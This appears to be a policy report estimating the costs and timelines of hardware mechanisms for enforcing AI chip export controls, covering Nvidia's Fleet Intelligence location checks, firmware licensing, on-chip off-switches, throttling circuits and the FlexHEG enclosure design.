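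The service also checks that each GPU is genuine. The agent collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs these measurements using a certificate stored on the chip. A separate Nvidia service compares them with the expected values for that firmware. The checks run daily or whenever the customer requests them.

Nvidia has been less clear about how it determines location. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would locate a chip by timing its communication with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services do. Nvidia's current *Get inventory report* documentation lists a country, city, latitude, longitude and public internet address for each server, but it does not explain whether the coordinates come from timing, the internet address or both. The method matters because an internet address is much easier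 to fake than a short delay.

A secure scheme also has to time the chip's own signed reply, as IAPS proposed, but Nvidia does not mention timing in its description of its attestation check. If the timing and the signature are separate steps, a smuggler in Shanghai might route the agent's traffic through a computer in Malaysia. The GPU's signature would still be valid because it covers the firmware and configuration rather than the location. Nvidia may have protections against this that it has not published.

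Since version 1.5, customers have been able to download inventory reports that Nvidia has digitally signed. Nvidia's *Reports* documentation recommends these reports for audits and regulatory compliance. Inspectors can use the signature to verify that Nvidia's service produced the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the signature would still be valid if the service had recorded the wrong location.

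### Which chips and customers it covers

At its release, Fleet Intelligence supported three generations of data-centre GPUs (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but offered attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added support for the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, including the A100 and L40, which the service had previously rejected. The notes do not mention extending attestation to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

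That gap affects the chips that smugglers are known to have traded. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. They were A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, all from generations before Blackwell. Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, so the hardware does not seem to rule it out. The planned service would also rely on security functions that Nvidia's GPUs have had since Hopper, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Nvidia may have decided that the older chips' protection was too weak, or that the work was not worthwhile. The first explanation would weaken the six-month estimate, which assumes that existing chips are secure enough.

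Until November 2026, customers could decline to use Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made the software unlikely to stop smuggling. Nvidia then used its influence over supply to impose its first requirement. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official partners, which gives them preferred access to scarce chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, according to Tom's Hardware.

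The 30 November requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that it covers "some" overseas providers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reported that the start date, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusal were still unknown. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

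The requirement does not cover the shell companies that smuggle chips through third countries, since they do not rent out computing power and never have to plug the chips in. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery, which could reveal missing chips. This combination of software and visits resembles the one CSET recommended. Nvidia has not published how many sites it will visit or what the visits will cost.

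The 100,000 GPU figure is also hard to interpret. It shows that the software works on many machines, which partly answers the complaint that nobody has tried such a system at scale. However, Nvidia has not disclosed how many of those GPUs are outside the United States, how many have attestation, or how often the reported location is wrong. Nvidia's own cloud alone contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs. TecnoAndroid noted that the total indicates roughly how widely customers use the tool, not how well it prevents diversion. To judge that, a regulator would need results from chips at known locations, including some whose owners were trying to cheat.

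### What it costs Nvidia and its customers

Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. It can recover the cost through chip sales, so the price is no guide to its spending. Nvidia has not announced a development budget, team size or yearly operating cost for Fleet Intelligence. The three senior posts it announced on 30 November, for compliance, security and national-security intelligence, cover its export business as a whole.

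If Nvidia published a total, it would overstate the cost of verifying locations. Most of the changes from version 1.1 to 1.9 concern alerts, charts, error reports and dashboards, which Nvidia's customers want for their own reasons. A fair estimate would include only the additional work on location, attestation and signed reports. But a company without such a maintenance tool would also have to pay for the agent and the cloud service.

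Even a high guess at the development cost is small next to the price of the chips. If Nvidia spent $10 million, ten times the researchers' highest figure for firmware, and spread it over 100,000 GPUs, the cost would be $100 each, or about 0.3 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip. The share would fall as more customers enrolled. This excludes running costs and any measures needed to resist a determined smuggler.

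The burden on customers is easier to judge. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes a short installation, after which a server appears on the dashboard within about one to five minutes. Nvidia (2026) lists the agent's load as under 1 per cent of the server's central processor and under 100 megabytes of memory. Because the agent runs on that processor, it should take little computing power from the GPUs. Customers with strict security rules may spend far more time deciding whether to allow the connection than installing the agent.

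### Google's tracking of its own chips

Google had a tracking system before Nvidia did. In May 2025, two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracked its in-house AI chips, and other chips across its data centres, for security purposes. Google did not respond to a request for comment, and the article gives no cost or development time.

Google's system has an easier task than one built to meet an export mandate would. Google owns the chips, the buildings and much of the network that connects them, and it wants correct answers. It can compare a chip's reply with its own stock records and send an employee to look at the rack. Nvidia has to rely on customers who control the servers and who, in a few cases, may want to deceive it. The report therefore supports the claim that tracking chips across a large fleet is practical, but not that it would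 be cheap against an owner's wishes.

### Earlier chips that Nvidia restricted on purpose

Nvidia has limited its own products before, sometimes within weeks. In early 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. On 18 February Nvidia announced that a new card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect the calculations used to mine Ethereum and run them at about half speed. The card went on sale a week later. On 18 May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made versions of three other cards.

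Nvidia's mining limiter was a simple disabling mechanism, and card owners had a strong incentive to defeat it. Nvidia described it as a secure handshake between the card's driver, firmware and silicon. In March 2021, the company accidentally released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. Outside programmers later recovered part of the lost speed on other cards, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored all of it. The protection had lasted a little over 14 months against opponents with far fewer resources than a state. Data-centre chips have stronger security functions, so a modern lock might last longer. But the mining limiter shows that a restriction's release date is a poor measure of when it becomes dependable.

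Nvidia's export variants also appeared quickly. TechRepublic's *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* explains that the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, which led Nvidia to develop weaker versions. On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 there. By 7 November, about ten weeks later, Nvidia had publicly confirmed a replacement, the A800. It exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which kept it under the government's limit. Tighter rules in October 2023 covered the A800 as well. Details of the next variant, the H20, emerged within a month, but deliveries did not begin until 2024.

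These schedules are too short to use as forecasts for new security hardware, because reducing a chip's performance is much easier than adding a function that has to withstand attack. Nvidia made the A800 by slowing the connections on a design it was already manufacturing. It did not have to invent a way to protect a key, measure time, or stop the owner from tampering with the result.

Engineering estimates also leave out the cost of rule changes. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed to comply with earlier controls, as Tom's Hardware reported. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The government later allowed sales again in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. A chipmaker that builds a feature to meet one version of a rule may have to write off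 far more than its engineering budget if the rule changes.

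## Published estimates for disabling and licensing mechanisms

Disabling mechanisms have far fewer published cost figures than location verification. Designers have estimated the months, person-years or transistors their designs would need, but only one design has a published budget, of $10 million to $100 million. That design is the most ambitious, so its budget is a poor guide to the cost of a simpler mechanism.

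Reuters reported in May 2025 that Representative Foster was planning a bill to make regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and for preventing chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Reuters noted that blocking unlicensed chips would be technically harder than tracking them. The Chip Security Act focuses on tracking, and its June 2026 text does not require a kill switch. A licensing requirement would probably need a separate law or a new export rule.

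The digital licences in these designs are files that the chip reads, unlike export licences, which are government permissions to ship a chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides a digital licensing scheme into three parts: the licence, a meter that records how much work the chip has done, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The paper describes research on hardware-based licensing as "currently nascent", which helps to explain why few estimates have been published.

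### Offline licensing by firmware update

The cheapest design changes no hardware. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed a form of offline licensing that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. Petrie is the former Intel firmware engineer who thought that location checks would not be much work for Nvidia. His licensing scheme works like this:

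1. A regulator signs a small file with its secret key. The file names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
2. When the chip starts up, its firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the serial number, which must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. The firmware records the serial number in protected memory, so that the owner cannot use the same licence again, and lets the chip run.
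4. The firmware counts down the allowance. At zero, the chip halts until it receives another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which would last about 8.2 days at 1,410 MHz, the clock speed of Nvidia's A100. A chip that ran continuously for five years at that speed would need about 220 such licences.

Existing chips may not have room to record that many licences. Petrie suggested using spare fuses, which are memory bits that a chip can change only once, but thought only tens or hundreds might be free. If a chip has 100 spare fuses and uses one per licence, each licence has to last at least 18 days. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but a smuggled chip would run for longer before it stopped. Alternatively, the chip could avoid using fuses by sending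 the regulator a fresh random number at every start-up and waiting for a signed reply. The approval service would then have to work whenever a customer restarts a machine.

Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the main security features the scheme needs. The chip checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature, and it prevents older versions from being reinstalled, which implies that it has some protected memory. The chipmaker would still have to write the code that meters and halts the chip, and somebody would have to run a service that assesses applications and signs licences. Petrie recommended that regulators decide on applications and that chipmakers distribute the licences from their existing servers.

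Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. He thought chipmakers could deploy the scheme within a year in the best case. He called the development times rough because the details of chip designs are not public, but he expected the work to be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to distinguish one kind of calculation from another. His estimates are an informed engineer's judgements and do not include a task list, team size or budget. For example, ten engineers working for six months at $240,000 a year each would cost $1.2 million. Testing a mechanism that can halt chips could easily cost more than writing the code.

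Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, has not yet undertaken a project that tests the one-year estimate. Twenty months after Petrie published it, the company was still stressing that its GPUs contained no kill switch. Customers would also have to install the finished update on chips they already own, and they would have little reason to do so. Petrie suggested that governments could compel them to install it, or make it a condition of easier export approval in future. Chipmakers could also make it a condition of the warranty.

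Firmware licensing is cheap but gives weaker protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which someone disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can wrongly succeed, and the chip then runs the attacker's firmware. Petrie accepted that physical attacks were possible but expected them to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Firmware licensing therefore suits a regulator concerned mainly with ordinary smugglers rather than state laboratories.

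### Off-switches inside the processor

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny "security blocks" across the processor to resist physical attacks. Each block controls a small but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The most advanced chips have features too small for most common circuit-editing tools to modify.

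Each block generates a random number and sends it to the authorising body to be signed. The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into the circuit. A valid signature increases the block's allowance, which falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the power goes off.

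Petrie estimated that 10,000 security blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. The estimate is based on a published circuit for checking signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie rounded this up to 40,000 for a complete block. The arithmetic is sound, but the circuit comes from another context, and nobody has laid out the blocks in a real AI chip, where wiring and meeting timing requirements also take up space.

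Petrie did not estimate the cost of the engineering, which could be expensive despite the small area. Designers would have to place the blocks so that no useful calculation could avoid them, then audit the finished layout. Petrie also recommended mixing several kinds of block so that one flaw would not defeat them all, and each kind would need its own design and testing. He acknowledged that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's physical design. He gave no schedule, noting only that hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture.

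Having so many blocks also makes accidental failures more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Among one million chips at $30,000 each, that would be 10,000 chips worth $300 million. Designing chips to work around faulty blocks would reduce this loss, but it would also help an attacker. Petrie says chip designers can control this risk of accidental failure with the methods they already use for a processor's many other standard circuits.

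Issuing the licences would be a much larger operation than under the firmware scheme. In one calculation, Petrie assumed one million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The firmware scheme, with one eight-day licence per chip, would need between one and two a second for the same number of chips. Using a single signature for many blocks could reduce the load. Petrie did not estimate the running cost of either scheme.

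A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates circuits that restrict an A100's access to its own memory. The circuits are meant to restrain a misbehaving AI model, but an expired licence could also trigger them. The simulations cover both phases of a language model's response, reading the prompt and writing the reply.

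| Restriction, at its strongest setting | Speed lost while reading the prompt | Speed lost while writing the reply | Added flip-flops (one-bit storage circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less space in the shared on-chip cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Longer delay in reaching the cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer replies from the cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Less access to each core's local memory | 63% | 17% | None |

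Each restriction mainly affects one phase, so a regulator would need at least two to slow both phases substantially. The four restrictions together add 26,200 flip-flops. Even at 30 transistors per flip-flop, that is under 800,000 transistors, or about 0.001 per cent of an H100's total. The chip settles at its lower speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 57 microseconds on an A100 (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake).

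Ma and Forzani kept the circuits small by adapting mechanisms that processors already contain, which should also make the circuits easier to test. However, the circuits only carry out the slowdown. A licensing scheme would also need hardware to check licences and trigger the restriction securely, which the flip-flop counts do not include. The paper gives no monetary cost or development schedule.

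### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious proposal puts each AI chip, or a group of chips, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate processor that checks how the owner uses the chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea, called FlexHEG for short. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a fuller series of reports in 2025.

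This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can monitor, encrypt or block the data passing through. A regulator, a group of governments or the processor's owner could give it rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement to hold a valid licence. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the chip if none arrived. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger the deletion of the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

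Petrie and Aarne outlined a programme in which an outside organisation could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million. They divided the programme into four projects and estimated the labour for each.

| Project | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Enclosure that shows signs of tampering | 2 to 10 |
| Guarantee processor, including a review of existing ones | 12 to 44 |
| System for recording and checking each chip's calculations | About 24 |
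| Software that compares those records with the rules | 4 for basic rules, and at least 10 more for complex ones |

The total is 42 person-years at the low end and at least 92 at the high end. At $240,000 per person-year, the labour would cost $10 million to $22 million, which matches the bottom of the budget range. The rest of the range allows for higher salaries, test chips, security testing and setbacks. Petrie and Aarne judged these amounts from experience and did not derive the budget from the labour estimates.

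The programme ends with a working system, so the budget excludes the cost of putting one on every chip. The 2024 team expected the added processor to be cheap relative to the AI chip and saw no major reason for the enclosure to be expensive, but gave no figure for either. The team was also building a demonstration unit for under $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. That unit was not meant to meet all the security requirements, so its price is a poor guide to the cost of a production version.

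Petrie and Aarne suggested that data-centre owners might tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent to satisfy a regulation, and 20 per cent with high-level support. On a $30,000 chip, this is $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively. These figures are targets for the designers rather than estimates of what the system would cost.

#### Slowdown from encryption

The guarantee processor's largest effect on performance may come from encrypting the data that enters and leaves the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so encrypting B bytes a second would use this share of its computing power:

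share = B × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The result depends on where the enclosure's boundary is, because data moves much faster near the processor than on the wider network.

| Data to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power | Value on a $30,000 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the wider network | 128 | 0.5% | $150 |
| Traffic between neighbouring GPUs | 900 | 3% | $900 |
| Traffic to the chip's main memory | 3,000 | 11% | $3,300 |

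For one million chips, a 3 per cent loss would be worth $900 million, nine times the high end of the development budget. These are order-of-magnitude calculations from rough inputs. The 2024 version took its operations-per-byte figure from Wikipedia and the AI model Claude, while the 2025 version counted the steps in the encryption method. Both gave about 3 per cent for traffic between GPUs.

Dedicated encryption circuits could avoid most of the slowdown but would need extra silicon and power. The H100 already has such circuits for its network traffic. Advanced network cards encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second, so encrypting traffic between neighbouring GPUs would need the capacity of about nine cards.

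Besides the burden of encryption, the guarantee processor may delay data while inspecting it. Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the published literature had not yet addressed how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through such a processor. The encryption figures partly fill that gap, but they don't measure delay. AI training is sensitive to delay because thousands of chips repeatedly wait for one another's results. The best way to measure the delay would be to run real workloads on a prototype.

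#### Heat, repairs and time

Companies such as IBM already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for small security processors, but AI chips produce far more heat. The 2024 team calculated that 700 watts passing through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick would make the chip 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Some newer chips give off 1,200 watts. Designers could instead run cooling liquid through the wall, but every opening for the liquid needs protection against probes.

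Repairs are also harder if nobody may open the enclosure. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. One solution is to seal spare chips inside the enclosure. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year found at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a rack of 72 chips would lose between one and two on average in five years. Two spares alone would add $60,000, or 2.8 per cent, to the cost of the rack, which is more than the 1 to 2 per cent that Petrie and Aarne thought owners would normally tolerate. About one rack in five would still need a third spare.

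Petrie and Aarne thought that deployment could take two to four years if the system proved easy to combine with existing chips, through firmware or an added component. Otherwise, chip designers would have to build it in. Petrie and Aarne estimated that this would take one to four years for all leading designs, but noted that Nvidia does not publish its development schedules. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI, they estimated that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work.

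The paper set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. A project that began in April 2025, when the paper was written, would have finished between spring 2027 and spring 2029 even with easy integration, so only the fastest version would have met the goal.

### Older forecasts and readiness ratings

Two January 2024 reports from American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and RAND, did much to bring these ideas into the policy debate. According to Ansari's summary, the CNAS report estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. The RAND report described an offline licensing scheme in which an unlicensed chip would run at 1 per cent of its normal performance. Ten thousand smuggled chips would then have the computing power of 100 normal ones, whereas an 80 per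 cent slowdown like the one Ma and Forzani simulated would leave them with the power of 2,000.

Later work has made parts of both reports out of date. Petrie's firmware design offered a weaker version within a year, without requiring new chips. His 2025 paper added transistor counts to the earlier, general proposal for hardware licensing. Nvidia also now offers attestation of its newer GPUs commercially through Fleet Intelligence.

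The CNAS estimate of development time, 18 months to four years, is harder to judge. Counted from January 2024, that range runs from July 2025 to January 2028. But the estimate covers how long the work would take leading chip firms once they started, so a missed date would not disprove it if the firms never began.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. This is compatible with Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years, which also covers deployment. However, Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political support and expected most of the mechanisms in their report to need years of research first.

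Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms by technical readiness. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while one rated "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Off-switches built into the silicon | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Compute licences that the hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
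| Cryptographic licences that build on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Cryptographic licences that can withstand a determined attacker | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

One mechanism could take years longer to develop than another with the same rating, because the ratings don't measure time. Ansari based them on published work, so they would not reflect unpublished progress at a chip company. When sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings do support the distinction between firmware and silicon. A licence that relies on a chip's existing security features is mainly an engineering task, while one that must withstand tampering by a state with physical access to the chip still needs research.

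### Whether an off-switch creates a new security risk

Critics object that a mechanism for disabling smuggled chips could also disable legitimate ones. This was the more serious part of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's comparison with the Clipper chip. Someone who stole the authorising body's secret key could issue unlimited licences and defeat the scheme. Destroying every copy of the key could permanently disable every chip that depended on it. A network failure could also disable chips for as long as it lasted.

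Petrie proposed a defence against each of these. Every licence could require signatures from several independent organisations, so that stealing one key would not be enough. Different batches of chips could use different keys, and the authorising body could keep encrypted backups in several countries. Licences could last for days, leaving time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. The blocks only check signatures and need no secret key, so taking a chip apart would not reveal a key that unlocks others.

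Another advantage over a remote kill switch is that the design has no "off" command for an attacker to send. Chips stop only when their licences run out, so an attacker would have to block renewals for days while the operators tried to restore them. Petrie and colleagues would keep FlexHEG's self-destruct function entirely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

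These defences make a mass shutdown much less likely, but they do not remove the risk. A flaw in the licensing circuits could still stop chips that have valid licences, a risk that does not exist without those circuits. If a $30,000 chip lasts five years, each day of its life costs about $16, so a one-day shutdown of one million chips would waste about $16 million, excluding buildings, staff and the customers' own losses. The defences also cost money, since every extra signer needs secure equipment and staff around the clock, but Petrie's paper does not estimate what they would cost.

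Foreign buyers may worry more about the authorising government than about hackers. Ansari considered this the main objection to remote disablement, because whoever controls the licences gains leverage over every country that relies on the chips. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip would reduce that leverage, but Ansari found only conceptual proposals for doing so. Shared control would also complicate an American export control, since the US government could no longer withhold a licence on its own.

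### Which costs have published estimates

An empty cell means the proposals contain no figure. "Slowdown" refers to a chip with a valid licence, since the mechanism is meant to slow unlicensed ones.

| Mechanism | Money | Time | Chip area | Slowdown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing by firmware | | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a robust version, up to a year for deployment | None | | Judged by Petrie |
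| Embedded off-switches | | | 0.5% of an H100's transistors for 10,000 blocks | | Calculated by Petrie |
| Memory throttles, without the licence check | | | 26,200 flip-flops for all four | | Calculated from the designs of Ma and Forzani |
| FlexHEG, added to existing chips | $10 million to $100 million for development | Under 2 years to design and test; 2 to 4 years to deploy | None | 0.5% to 11%, depending on the traffic encrypted | Money and time judged by Petrie and Aarne and Scher and Thiergart; slowdown calculated |
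| FlexHEG, built into new chips | | 1 to 4 years to change the designs; 3.7 to 7.9 years including replacement of older chips | | 0.5% to 11%, as above | Design time judged; replacement time estimated from Epoch AI's data |
| Yearly operation of any licensing scheme | | | | | |

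## Estimating the engineering cost from chip design data

Nobody has published a price for building off-switches or other licensing circuits into an AI processor, but an outsider can estimate one from data the chip industry publishes. The method is to list the tasks the circuit would add, price each one, and divide the total by the number of chips made. The inputs are rough because chipmakers rarely disclose their costs, but they are good enough to show which costs are large.

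### The work from specification to certification

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, describe 13 steps between a blank whiteboard and mass production. For a security feature, most of the engineering cost arises in six stages:

1. Engineers write a specification, which sets out what the feature must do, which attacks it must withstand, and how much space and power it may use.
2. They design the circuit by describing it in code. Only about 20 to 30 per cent of the code in most modern chips is custom work. The rest comes from earlier designs or from blocks that other companies license out.
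3. They verify the code by simulating millions of randomly generated cases and by proving some properties mathematically. Proof suits security features well. It can establish, for example, that only privileged software ever reaches a certain part of the chip.
4. They turn the code into a physical layout, check it against the factory's rules and send it to the factory at tape-out. The factory then makes the masks, which work like stencils for printing each layer of the chip.
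5. They test the first chips on custom boards, look for faults and decide whether the design needs a corrected version.
6. An outside laboratory may test the security functions, and a government body may certify them.

Verification takes the most labour. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 per cent of total effort, depending on the design, and *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on automated chip design, cites estimates of over half of total spending. Wong and colleagues report that about 90 per cent of the test cases go quickly, but the last 10 per cent can take weeks of specially written tests. The team then freezes the code, and any later change must go through formal checks and re-verification. A legal requirement is therefore much cheaper to meet if it arrives before the freeze.

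### What a whole chip costs

International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, produced the best-known estimates of chip design costs. It estimated that a fairly large chip on 2-nanometre technology, the newest generation, would cost $725 million to develop, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification. But the estimate assumes a company that owns no existing designs and develops everything from scratch, as Shilov explained in *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*.

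IBS has also lowered its figures as each technology matured. Its estimate for a 16- or 14-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018. The trade publication Semiconductor Engineering calculated that a similar discount would cut the 2018 estimate for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to around $280 million. It concluded that no chip has ever cost as much as the published estimates, because every design reuses earlier work. It still thought the estimates were the right order of magnitude for the most advanced chips.

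| Chip | Estimated cost | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm, large | $725 million | Everything from scratch, including software |
| New leading-edge design | Well over $400 million | Bringing the design to market over 18 to 36 months |
| 5 nm | $542 million, or about $280 million after the discount | IBS's 2018 estimate and Semiconductor Engineering's adjustment |
| 7 nm, by start-ups | $50 million to $75 million | Design, software and tape-out |

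The last row comes from *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* by SemiAnalysis, whose analysts had worked with several of the start-ups. Most of the gap between $50 million and $725 million reflects the type of chip and how much the company can reuse. Nvidia can reuse a great deal, but it also spends hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a whole product line, according to Shilov.

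The masks are easier to price. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2022 that a full set cost over $1 million at 28 nanometres, over $10 million at 7, and around $40 million at 3. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), a paper on building a language model directly into silicon, priced more than 200 sets at $6 billion, or at most about $30 million each. Advanced chips need many masks for extreme ultraviolet light, and a panellist in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) said these cost around six times as much as ordinary optical masks.

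### One block in a chip that is coming anyway

The cost of a security mandate is the difference between the cost of a chip with the security block and the cost of the same chip without it. None of these totals measures that difference, because Nvidia would design its next processor and buy the masks even without a mandate. If Nvidia adds the block to the design before tape-out, the masks that print the rest of the chip also print the block at no extra charge.

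If the government imposes the requirement after tape-out, the chipmaker must either wait for the next generation or buy a new mask set for $30 million to $40 million, in addition to the engineering cost. The same circuit could therefore cost twice as much if the law's deadline falls before the next generation.

Scaling the $725 million headline figure by share of transistors probably underestimates the cost of a security feature. Petrie's off-switches would take up 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors, which would put their cost at $3.6 million. But much of a GPU consists of the same few units repeated many times, so its design cost per transistor is small. A security block is new, and engineers have to check how it interacts with everything around it.

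Counting engineers gives a better estimate. The table below does this for a hypothetical security block, assuming $400,000 per engineer-year. That is more than the $240,000 the Congressional Budget Office used for a BIS official, because chip engineers earn more and need expensive software and computers. All the quantities are illustrative, but the table assigns half the labour to verification to match the industry's experience.

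| Task | Engineer-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4 | $1.6 million |
| Circuit design | 10 | $4 million |
| Verification | 25 | $10 million |
| Physical layout and tape-out | 7 | $2.8 million |
| Testing the first chips | 4 | $1.6 million |
| Licensed designs, equipment and outside security tests | | $6 million |
| One-in-ten chance of needing an extra $40 million mask set | | $4 million |
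| Total | 50 | $30 million |

Adapting the block to two more chip designs, at $10 million each, would bring the total to $50 million. Two published figures suggest 50 engineer-years is a reasonable order of magnitude. Petrie and Aarne allowed 12 to 44 person-years for FlexHEG's guarantee processor, a comparable piece of work. Arm, which licenses processor designs, told Semiconductor Engineering that one customer had saved 80 engineering years on a high-end chip by starting from Arm's pre-built parts, though those parts would make up far more of a chip than a security block does.

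Labour may also become cheaper. *Design Conductor* describes an AI agent that, without human help, designed a complete processor able to run Linux at 1.5 GHz. If such agents halved the labour cost in the table, the total would fall from $30 million to $20 million. The cost of masks and outside laboratories would stay the same, so it would make up a larger share of the total.

### Faults in the first chips

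The one-in-ten chance of an extra mask set may look optimistic, given how rarely new chips work first time. Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, surveys the industry every two years with Wilson Research Group. The latest edition, the *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. People working on central processors, GPUs and AI accelerators were strongly represented.

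*The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), by Harry Foster of Siemens, reports that only 5 per cent of the conventional-chip group said their first silicon was good enough to produce, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. If all 320 people in the group answered the question, that is 16 people. Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule. In the 2024 survey, 75 per cent were behind schedule, up from 67 per cent in the previous edition, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*.

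The longer trend is less certain. First-time success was 24 per cent before 2024, but that year the organisers stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began using a commercial sample provider. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore advises caution when comparing exact values from before and after the change. The 14.4 and 5 per cent figures both come from surveys that used the new method, and the fall between them is too large to be sampling error alone if the respondents are typical.

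Logic errors remain a major cause of respins, but respondents also reported firmware, power, timing and security problems as causes. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest failures increasingly arise where separately checked parts meet. A licensing circuit would have to work with the chip's start-up firmware, power management and main computing units, which is a reason to budget more for verification than the circuit's size suggests.

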